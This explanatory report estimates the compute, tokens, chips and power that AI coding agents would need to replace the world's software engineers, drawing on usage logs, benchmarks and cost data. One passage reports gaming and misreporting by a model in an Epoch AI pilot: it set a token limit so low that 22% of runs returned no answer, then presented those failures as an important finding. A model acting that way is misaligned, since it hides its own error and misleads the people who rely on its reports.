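# Compute and infrastructure needed to automate the world's software production with AI agents

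## The question and the calculation that answers it

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. About 30 million people did this work in 2025, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Coding agents, which are AI language models run in a loop with tools, now do a growing part of it. They read files, edit code and run tests until a task is done. Agents run on specialised chips in data centres. How many chips, and how much electricity to power them, would agents need to do all the software work that people now do?

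Forecasters ask how much compute is needed because even a model that could do everything an engineer does would change little if the world had chips for only a small fraction of the work. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) counts a task as one that AI could readily automate only if AI is capable of performing it and there is enough computing capacity to run copies in place of every person who does it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already perform, or about one for every four software engineers in the world. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, or from one for every 75 engineers to ten for every engineer, so the estimate does little to settle whether there are enough chips.

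Whether there will be enough chips to run the agents has to be calculated, because agents now use millions of tokens in a day of work. A developer that owns enough chips to train a very capable model can afterwards use them to run a great many copies. In the simplest version of his forecast, Davidson assumes that enough copies become available soon after the ability does, and he judges this an acceptable simplification. It was easier to accept in 2023, before agents used so many tokens.

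### Tokens, agents and chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, alternates between inference and tool use. If a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, the agent software sends the model that instruction and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a command to print the file. The software runs the command, appends the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which may then output a call to edit the file or run a test. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message without a tool call, which may take hundreds of rounds.

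Each pass therefore starts from a longer text than the last. The context length is the number of tokens the model takes as input when it generates the next one. If an agent added 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps and the chips reprocessed the whole text every time, they would process about 5 million input tokens for a text of 100,000. The KV cache avoids most of this repetition by storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. A token whose results come from the cache is a cached token. Bolin explains that, with the cache working, computation grows in proportion to the length of the session rather than to its square. A usage log may still show 5 million input tokens, nearly all of them cached, which is one reason raw token counts are misleading.

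Requests in real coding sessions also contain far more tokens than the replies. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) builds a benchmark from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the paper's runs with one large model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and the median reply had 413 tokens.

In prefill, the chips process all the new input at once, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast they can do it. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that for each token, the chips must read both the KV cache and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) from memory. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's calculation, take up 500 gigabytes. The KV cache for one request of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, and a request of 128,000 tokens needs sixteen times as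 much. Both the weights and the cache sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. One read of the weights can serve many agents, but each agent has its own cache that must also be read, so a chip serves fewer tokens per second when contexts are long.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit suits training better than agents, because a conversion based on arithmetic speed leaves out memory, which decode depends on. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One H100-equivalent of recent chips may therefore serve noticeably more agents than one of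 older chips.

People often confuse gigawatts with gigawatt-hours. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use, equal to one billion watts. A gigawatt-hour is the amount of electricity a one-gigawatt load uses in an hour. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares to a microwave oven running nonstop. A million such chips draw about one gigawatt and use about 24 gigawatt-hours a day. The size of the power plant and grid connection depends on gigawatts, and the electricity bill depends on gigawatt-hours. Data-centre power figures should be labelled as either IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or total power, which also includes cooling and other overhead.

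### The formula

The unit of work here is the engineer-day, what one human software engineer does in an eight-hour day. The number of chips then follows from four quantities:

**chips needed = (engineer-days per day × tokens per engineer-day) ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × share of time in use)**

The top line is the number of tokens the work requires each day. The bottom line is the number of tokens one chip delivers each day, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Dividing the top by the bottom gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the watts per chip gives the power, and multiplying it by the price per chip gives the hardware cost.

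Two mistakes can ruin the result. The first is counting different tokens in the numerator and the denominator. At Epoch AI's working ratio of 25,000 input tokens to 1,000 output tokens, counting all tokens in the numerator but only output tokens in the denominator overstates the number of chips needed by a factor of 26. This calculation uses output tokens in both, and the chip's speed accounts for the work of reading the input.

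The other mistake is to confuse the share of time in use, which is the fraction of the day a chip has work to do, with utilisation, which is the fraction of its theoretical arithmetic speed it achieves while working. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% in its count of digital workers. A measured number of tokens per second already reflects utilisation, so applying it again gives an estimate of several times too many chips.

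### A firm of 100 engineers

Suppose a firm wants agents to do the work of its 100 engineers. A day of one engineer's work takes 10 million output tokens, and each chip generates 1,000 tokens per second across all the agents it serves and is in use half the day. These round numbers are only for illustration.

The firm needs 100 × 10 million, or 1 billion, tokens a day. One chip delivers 1,000 × 86,400 × 0.5, or 43.2 million, tokens a day, so the firm needs about 23 chips.

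At 1,000 watts each, the 23 chips draw 23 kilowatts, or about 550 kilowatt-hours a day if they draw that much around the clock. At the H100's release price of $34,000 each, they would cost about $780,000, though newer chips cost more and this figure excludes the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, 23 busy chips serve about 660 concurrent agents (agents running at the same moment), or between six and seven for each engineer.

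The answer depends heavily on two of the inputs. The table repeats the calculation with other values for these two, keeping the 100 engineers and the half-day of use fixed. The slow and fast chip speeds come from dividing Epoch AI's estimates of total output by the roughly 3.5 million Nvidia chips they cover. The slow speed is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, and the fast speed is for requests with 8,000.

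| Output tokens per engineer-day | Chips at 145 tokens per second | Chips at 1,000 tokens per second | Chips at 5,800 tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 16 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 million | 160 | 23 | 4 |
| 25 million | 400 | 58 | 10 |

From corner to corner the requirement varies a thousandfold, for the same firm and the same work.

The other inputs contribute little to this spread. Estimates of the number of software engineers run from 20 million to 50 million, so the central figure of 30 million is probably right within a factor of two. Power per chip is about as certain. The share of time the chips are in use cannot exceed one, so a guess of one half can be too low by at most a factor of two. It could be too high by more than that if the agents ran only during one country's office hours, leaving the chips idle at night.

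The number of tokens per engineer-day is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The range of 1 million to 25 million comes from Epoch AI's conversions of token use at Meta and a reported spending limit at Apple. Engineers were still working in both cases, and an agent that replaces an engineer may need a quite different number of tokens.

Tokens per second per chip vary 40-fold in the table, even for a single model. The uncertainty is mostly about the workload, because nobody knows which model would do the world's software work or how long its contexts would be. Given a model, a chip and a context length, Epoch AI can calculate the speed and check it against benchmark runs. Speed is also connected to the number of tokens per task. A larger model may finish a task in fewer tokens, but a chip generates each one more slowly. An estimator should take both numbers from the same model and the same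 kind of session, but published figures seldom allow that.

### Training, replacement and new demand

People who speak of "the compute needed to automate software" may have any of three amounts in mind.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to train a capable model, which the developer uses once per model, however many agents run afterwards. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, treats training compute and inference compute as separate inputs. It also distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can perform from the number of digital workers available to perform them. Training uses the same chips as inference, so comparing the formula's result with all the AI chips in existence assumes that training stops. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference.

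The formula also gives the compute needed to replace the work that people do today, if engineer-days per day stay at their present number. This amount is artificial, since demand for software would hardly stay the same as its price collapsed. But it has a definite size and can be compared with the present stock of chips and the present wage bill.

The compute that people would buy once software is cheap has no such anchor. Epoch AI observes that cheaper tokens create new demand because more uses become worth paying for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) illustrates how far this could go. If the cost of compute for a given AI workload fell fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper also describes a possible upward pressure on costs, since more advanced models might need much more compute and a large part of useful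 work might need those models. In the formula, new demand raises the number of engineer-days, and a model that needs more compute lowers the tokens per second per chip, so either one increases the number of chips required.

Figures for present token traffic mainly reflect this last amount. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, but much of that traffic comes from searches and other uses that never were engineers' work. Using that growth rate in the formula to measure the replacement of engineers would wrongly count this new consumption as work engineers used to do.

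## How much software work there is, and what automating all of it means

The formula starts with engineer-days per day, which on a working day equals the number of software engineers in the world. Analysts' estimates of that number differ more than threefold, largely because they include different groups of people.

The highest count comes from SlashData (2025), a market research firm that combines surveys of developers with employment statistics. It estimated 47.2 million developers at the start of 2025, up from just over 31 million three years earlier, and now gives 48.4 million. Of the 2025 total, 36.5 million were professionals and nearly 11 million were amateurs (Bilic Arar, *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, estimated only 13.4 million professionals in 2023, while SlashData's estimate for 2022 was 21.8 million, so JetBrains must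 have used a much narrower definition. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* estimates that over 17 million developers use AI.

An estimate of the work to replace should count only professionals, since amateurs put in few hours and are not paid for them. Epoch AI's figure of 30 million is in the upper half of the 13 to 37 million range. All these figures are headcounts, so a person who programs one day a week counts as much as a full-time engineer.

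Agents can also work through weekends. At 250 working days a year, 30 million engineers supply 7.5 billion engineer-days, or about 20 million per calendar day. To match engineers' output on each working day, agents need the capacity to do 30 million engineer-days of work a day. If some of the work can wait for the weekend, a capacity of about 20 million is enough and needs a third fewer chips.

### What an engineer-day contains

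Code reaches users in stages. A developer writes code, saves related changes as a commit, and proposes the result to colleagues as a pull request. The colleagues review it, may ask for changes, and merge it into the program. Eventually the team packages a version as a release. Much of the job produces no code. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, mention defining what an application should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating across teams.

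Two sets of data give a rough idea of how much of the day goes to each. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. Before AI use spread there, developers were active in the company's code repositories on about 14 of roughly 21 working days a month. On the other days they were on leave or did things that repositories do not record, such as design, meetings and mentoring.

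The other data come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone until they finish a task brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only 30%.

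That gap gives a rough guess of the share of developers' time that went to writing code before AI. Suppose developers work the same hours as before, and every release needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. If they make 30% more releases, each release takes 23% less of their time. If AI cut the time spent writing code to almost nothing, writing must have taken about 23% of their time before. If AI made it only 2.8 times faster, in line with the increase in commits, writing must have taken about 36%. The share is probably lower inside companies, whose internal software isn't in the GitHub data and whose engineers have more meetings.

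An agent that only writes code would therefore replace less than half of an engineer's workday. Automating the whole job would also take tokens for the rest of the work.

### Choosing the unit

Analysts could measure software work in hours of human labour, code changes or finished releases. The choice of unit can change the estimate more than any disagreement about the number of engineers.

Suppose a developer's agents generate 10 million output tokens a day, the round number used for the firm of 100 engineers. With all the AI tools together, the developer makes 2.8 times as many commits as before. The agents have therefore added as many commits as 1.8 developers would make, using 5.6 million tokens a day per developer added. They have added only as many releases as 0.3 developers would make, which works out to 33 million tokens a day per developer added. The table repeats this calculation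 for every stage that Demirer and colleagues measured.

| Unit of output | Output with AI tools (before = 1) | Engineer-days added per day | Tokens per added engineer-day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 16.3 | 0.6 million |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 million |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.6 million |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 million |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 million |
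| Releases | 1.3 | 0.3 | 33 million |

The same developer with the same agents needs 54 times as many tokens per engineer-day by the last row as by the first.

Lines of code are the worst unit, because nobody wants more lines for their own sake. Pull requests are better, but their size changes over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines as AI use spread. Releases are closest to what customers receive, but they also depend on people at the later stages, so counting releases makes the agents look wasteful when their work is only waiting for a reviewer.

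Hours of human labour, the basis of the engineer-day, avoid these problems. They cover review and planning as well as code, and an estimator can multiply them by a headcount and compare the result with wages. But somebody must judge how long a person would have taken to do an agent's work. Some of the hours may also not need replacing, since engineers hold many meetings only because the work has to be divided among people.

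### Review and demand

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Conditions were close to ideal, since the company did not limit token use.

The company reached that point after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI's contribution to this increase is less certain. Comparing each developer with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and the data cannot show whether better models caused it. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant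 12% in older ones. This difference matters for a world total because much of the world's software is old.

Token use grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose from less than $2 to about $19. Part of the increase probably came from developers switching from another tool, Cursor, whose cost is not in these figures. Even so, multiplying last year's tokens per pull request by this year's pull requests would greatly underestimate this year's token use.

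Reviewers could not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

More chips would not have given those reviewers more hours in the day. Demirer and colleagues express this limit in a formula. They treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the effort that people add, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A value that low means that extra code does little to make up for missing human effort. If people's effort at a stage stays fixed while the code arriving there grows without bound, output at that stage rises at most by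 a factor of

**(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))**

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. With σ at 0.25 the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by 26%. If θ is 0.9, output slightly more than doubles.

This limit applies only while people do the later work. In the same model, the limit at a given stage disappears once AI output there needs no human review. The company in He and colleagues' study had begun to move that way when it handed review to AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is mildly encouraging, though this measure misses many defects and any gradual decline in code quality. An estimate for replacing engineers completely has to include the tokens AI uses for review. If human reviewers remain, the estimate has to allow for agents often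 waiting for them.

Demand is the other limit that more chips would not remove. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 on, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. This limit matters only for estimates that go beyond replacing today's work.

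### What agents can do now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, a little over three engineer-days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

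A 27-hour horizon means that models fail half their attempts at tasks that would take an engineer about three working days, so someone must still check which attempts succeeded. The tasks also suit automatic grading, unlike much of an engineer's work. Models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful.

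Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, giving models some of its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. In a pilot experiment, one model set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of six models, including new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the six met the employee standard.

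These are a research group's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models did better on coding and data analysis than on the rest. The results provide little evidence about whether agents can write programs, and more about the planning and judgment that take up much of an engineer's day. The scores may also understate the pace of progress, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task, which its staff now partly automate, once a model could usually do it on the first try.

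### From tasks to whole projects

Erdil and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, expect the full automation of software engineering to come surprisingly late, even if agents keep improving at tasks. By full automation they mean that technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. They point out that compilers already write nearly all machine code, and that programmers moved on to other work when compilers took that over. AI could similarly write nearly all the code while people decide what it should do.

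In May 2025, Mechanize found that agents lacked reliability and good performance over long contexts, among other abilities, and attributed these gaps to how agents are trained. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. A grader can easily check whether code passes a set of tests, but it is much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent understood a customer who had no clear specification in mind. Mechanize sells a remedy for this problem, so it benefits if the problem is seen as important, but METR's and Epoch AI's results 18 months later show the same split between work that is easy to grade and work that is not.

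Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives a different reason for doubt. Its author helped write the program that became Google Docs in about one person-year, and later led a project of roughly 100 person-years. In the small project, the developers could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they came up. The large one ran on thousands of servers, so engineers had to recognise patterns in months of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole class of them. They learned to do this by working on the system for years. If a separate agent does each task and keeps no memory of it afterwards, no agent builds up that knowledge. The author concludes that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can handle projects of 100 person-years or more.

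People who expect faster progress reply that an agent able to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them for a month can keep doing so for a year. The recent trend also supports them. The essay assumed a horizon of two hours and a doubling time of seven months, which put 100 person-years about 16 doublings away, in 2035. Both inputs are now out of date. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 100 person-years after about 13 doublings, in the second half of 2030. At that point agents would succeed in half their attempts at tasks of that length, and dependable work would take longer.

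The pace could also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic now advance about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

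The trend is good evidence that agents will soon do much longer pieces of checkable work. It is weaker evidence that they can run a large project, since even the longest tasks they now complete half the time are thousands of times shorter than 100 person-years. Applying today's token measurements to all software work also assumes that a day on a ten-year project uses about as many tokens as a day on a short task. The long project will use more per day if agents have to reread years of decisions and past faults before they can safely change a line.

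## How many tokens a day of software work uses

Nearly all the tokens that coding agents use come from rereading, because the model receives the whole session so far at every turn (one request and its reply). Total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, while output grows only linearly.

### A session of 50 turns

Suppose a session opens with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and project files. At each turn the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the next request is 2,000 tokens longer. Over n turns the input adds up to

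**total input = 20,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2**

Over 50 turns, the input totals 3.45 million tokens, though the last and longest request contains only 118,000. The output totals 25,000 tokens. Extending the session to 100 turns doubles the output but multiplies the input by 3.4, to 11.9 million tokens.

With caching, 118,000 of the input tokens count as fresh and the other 3.33 million are cached. The table prices both versions at the GPT-5 rates in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026): $1.25 per million fresh input tokens, $0.125 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

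| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fresh input tokens | 3,450,000 | 118,000 |
| Cached tokens | 0 | 3,332,000 |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost of input | $4.31 | $0.56 |
| Cost of output | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total cost | $4.56 | $0.81 |

Caching cuts the bill by about 80%. Cached tokens still account for 42 cents of the session's 81-cent cost, more than anything else, because there are 133 of them for every output token. Bai and colleagues also found that cached tokens made up the largest share of both token count and cost at every stage of real sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from planning to final cleanup.

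### Ten weeks of one engineer's sessions

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public record of a working engineer's token use. It covers one engineer's use of Claude Code between 9 June and 18 August 2026, which came to 42 sessions, 3,723 requests and 992.5 million tokens. Cached tokens made up 94.8% of the total, new text being added to the cache made up 4.9%, and output made up 0.4%.

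The remaining 0.02% is all that Anthropic's usage records list under plain "input tokens". Adding this field to the output tokens would count less than half a percent of the traffic.

In sessions of at least 20 turns, the average request read 70,000 tokens of cached context in the first tenth of the session and 372,000 in the last tenth. Context grew only 1.4-fold within a single task, so most of it was left over from earlier tasks in the same session. Even when the engineer only asked the agent to explain something, the task typically took 182,000 tokens, though most of these tasks used no tools.

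If every task had started in a fresh session, the same requests would have read 76% fewer cached tokens. The real saving would be smaller, since an agent with no history has to look up some of the same information again. But much of the context is there because people habitually continue old sessions, and a company running agents without people could start fresh ones more often.

Output per turn stayed about the same as the context grew. The engineer's agents wrote 3.6 million tokens in all, or about 70,000 per working day.

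This count leaves out most of the work done by subagents, separate agents that take over part of a task, because the main session's log includes only a subagent's final request. Vartziotis and colleagues added up the subagents' own logs for 106 delegated jobs and found 59.8 million tokens, compared with 6.0 million in the main logs. The omission hardly matters for this engineer, whose agent delegated work in only 6% of tasks, but it could make a tenfold difference for a company whose agents hand nearly everything to subagents.

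### Total tokens and output tokens

Companies usually publish total tokens, but the formula for the number of chips uses output tokens. Converting incorrectly between the two is the largest avoidable error in this part of the estimate.

The standard example is Meta, whose more than 85,000 employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). That is about 24 million tokens per employee per day. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for each output token and estimated that roughly 1 million of each employee's daily tokens were output. The assumption treats each request as a single exchange with 25,000 input tokens. For Vartziotis and colleagues' engineer, one token in every 274 was output. At that rate, the average Meta employee generated about 86,000 output tokens a day, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. The median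 request and reply in Quilici and colleagues' benchmark suggest that about one token in 214 is output.

Peter Steinberger's OpenAI bill allows an independent check. Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and now works at OpenAI, which pays for the tokens. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that a team of three ran about 100 Codex agents on the project for 30 days. The agents reviewed pull requests, looked for security holes, wrote fixes and watched for drops in performance. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. The bill was $1.3 million because the team used a faster, more expensive mode. At standard prices it would have been about $300,000.

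If one token in 26 had been output, the agents would have written 23 billion tokens. At the standard price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, the main model they used, the output alone would have cost about $700,000, more than twice the whole bill. Even if all the input had been free, at most about one token in 60 could have been output, unless cheaper models wrote much of it.

The number of requests gives a better estimate. If each reply contained between 400 and 1,000 tokens, as in the two sets of recorded sessions, the agents wrote between 3 and 7.6 billion tokens in the month, or 1 to 2.5 million per agent per 24-hour day.

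A lower estimate of output tokens does not proportionally reduce the number of chips needed, because an agent that reads 273 tokens for every one it writes has a long context, which makes chips generate tokens more slowly.

Counting cached tokens as fresh inflates cost estimates in a similar way. Munis multiplied the 281 billion tokens of Meta's heaviest user by $5 per million, the price of fresh input for Claude Opus 4.6, and got more than $1.4 million. If 95% of the tokens were cached and cost a tenth as much, the input would have cost about $200,000. The same mistake would inflate an estimate of the chips needed, because it would include the work of processing billions of tokens whose results were already stored.

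### From dollars to tokens

Many of the other figures are in dollars, and converting them to tokens requires the model's prices and the mix of tokens. Epoch AI converted a reported limit of $300 a day at Apple into 5 million output tokens at the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, assuming that 80% of the input was cached. That is $60 for each million output tokens, including the input that goes with them. In the mix that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, a million output tokens come with about 273 million input tokens, and together they cost around $220 at the same prices, so $300 buys 1.4 million output tokens. With Epoch AI's mix and the prices of Kimi K2.6, a much cheaper model, $300 buys 25 million output tokens.

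The Apple figure is also weak evidence because it may not apply to software engineers. Epoch AI describes it as a limit for some software engineers, but Saleem's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI* relays an anecdote about global sourcing teams on the business side. Apple was reportedly more likely to refuse to replace departing staff on teams that spent far less than their budget. Staff therefore had a reason to spend close to the $300 limit, but nobody has published what they spent.

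*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research staff used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the Opus prices above, $600 corresponds to 2.7 million output tokens with the recorded mix and 10 million with Epoch AI's mix. These conversions are accurate only to within a factor of a few, because OpenAI's staff use OpenAI's models rather than Opus.

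Another figure in the same report helps to choose between them. Agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Epoch AI's spot checks in the spring found that leading models write 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, an agent writing non-stop for eight hours would produce between 0.9 and 1.7 million tokens. The 3.1 agent-workdays could therefore yield at most about 5 million, and fewer in practice because agents spend part of their time waiting for tests and other tools. Ten million would be possible only if OpenAI runs its models much faster for its own staff than for its customers, which it may do.

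### Heavy users and typical users

Most developers use far fewer tokens than OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. At Opus prices, $13 buys between 60,000 and 220,000 output tokens. The usage of the engineer in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* would have cost about $16 per working day at those prices, so 70,000 tokens a day is probably close to ordinary use.

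AI spending varies greatly between companies and within them. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, cite data from the payments company Ramp, whose median customer spends $136 a year per employee on AI. The customer at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300 per employee, and the one at the 99th almost $90,000. They also talked to more than 50 companies. Most had capped spending, with limits from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month per employee. At many of the companies with caps, most employees never came near the limit. At Meta, the heaviest user's usage was about 400 times the average.

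Applying the OpenAI median to all 30 million engineers would therefore overstate present use about 46-fold if the other engineers spend as much as the average Claude Code developer. Many of them spend less or nothing.

However, typical users may be a worse guide to full automation than heavy users, because a developer who spends $13 a day on tokens still does most of the job and hands only part of it to agents. OpenAI's researchers hand over much more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, using several agents at once. Their use is closer to what a workforce of agents would need, but it includes considerable waste, because they pay nothing for their tokens and work for a company that sells them.

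### Tokens spent and work done

Employees sometimes use tokens just to raise their recorded usage. Engineers at Meta told *The Pulse* that colleagues ran agents "for little to no outcome" and that the top-ranked token users produced throwaway work. A Microsoft engineer admitted asking AI to prototype features that nobody intended to build, for fear of appearing to use too little AI. Salesforce showed its staff the minimum they were expected to spend. Epoch AI derived the low end of its range for engineers from Meta's 60 trillion tokens, which were used during this period.

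Agents also use tokens without making progress even when nobody is gaming a ranking. Bai and colleagues ran a controlled study of eight models using the open-source agent OpenHands. Each model made four attempts to fix each of 500 real problems from GitHub projects, and automatic tests checked the results.

When a model attempted the same problem several times, the run that used the most tokens used on average about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The success rate rose a little from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. In the high-token runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. All the models failed on the same 100 problems. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on each of these than on the problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

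The world total depends on which models do the work, but little on random variation between runs, which averages out over millions of tasks. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked in roughly the same order of token use on the problems they all solved. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a careful specification can also substantially reduce the tokens some coding tasks need.

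The study also casts doubt on using a fixed number of tokens per human hour. Experts estimated how long a developer would need for each problem, and their ranking agreed only modestly with the ranking by tokens used (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 11% of the problems estimated to take a person more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem estimated to take under 15 minutes. Given this overlap, token use probably rises more slowly than human time, at least for tasks of up to a few hours. Multiplying the tokens used on a short task up to a full day may therefore give too high an estimate.

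### Tokens for work of known length

Only one of the published figures divides tokens by a measured amount of human work. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would use 0.8 to 8 million tokens. Epoch AI priced these as output tokens, but if the counts include input, the true output is far lower.

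As a second approach, Epoch AI converted human thought into tokens. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. This is a poor estimate of what coding agents use, because they need many more tokens than a person for some tasks and fewer for others.

The figure from METR's tasks covers attempts, and some attempts fail. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a cost model that corrects for this. Simplified, it is

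**tokens = base tokens × (1 + r × n) × (1 + α × i/N)**

where r is the share of results that a reviewer or test rejects, and n is the average number of further attempts after a rejection. The last bracket stands for the growth of context: the i-th of N tasks in a sequence uses more tokens than the first, by an amount that depends on α.

In El-Ramly's example of a complex feature, 45% of results are rejected and each rejection leads to 1.8 further attempts, so the first bracket is 1.81. The second is 1.4, but it should apply only to input tokens, because a longer context adds input and Vartziotis and colleagues found no such growth in output. The 800,000 output tokens therefore become about 1.4 million, compared with about 2 million if both brackets are applied.

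El-Ramly also warns against applying it to token counts from usage logs, which already include the accumulated context. The numbers in the example are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the model on real projects.

The correction for rejected work is still useful. If an agent succeeds in half its attempts and retries until it succeeds, a rejection leads to two further attempts on average and the first bracket equals 2. GPT-5's 0.8 to 8 million tokens per engineer-day would become 1.6 to 16 million per day of finished work. This assumes that failures are reliably recognised, and at present people often have to do that. OpenAI reports that in the six months to July, its researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measure how long the agents ran, not the output of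 3.1 extra researchers.

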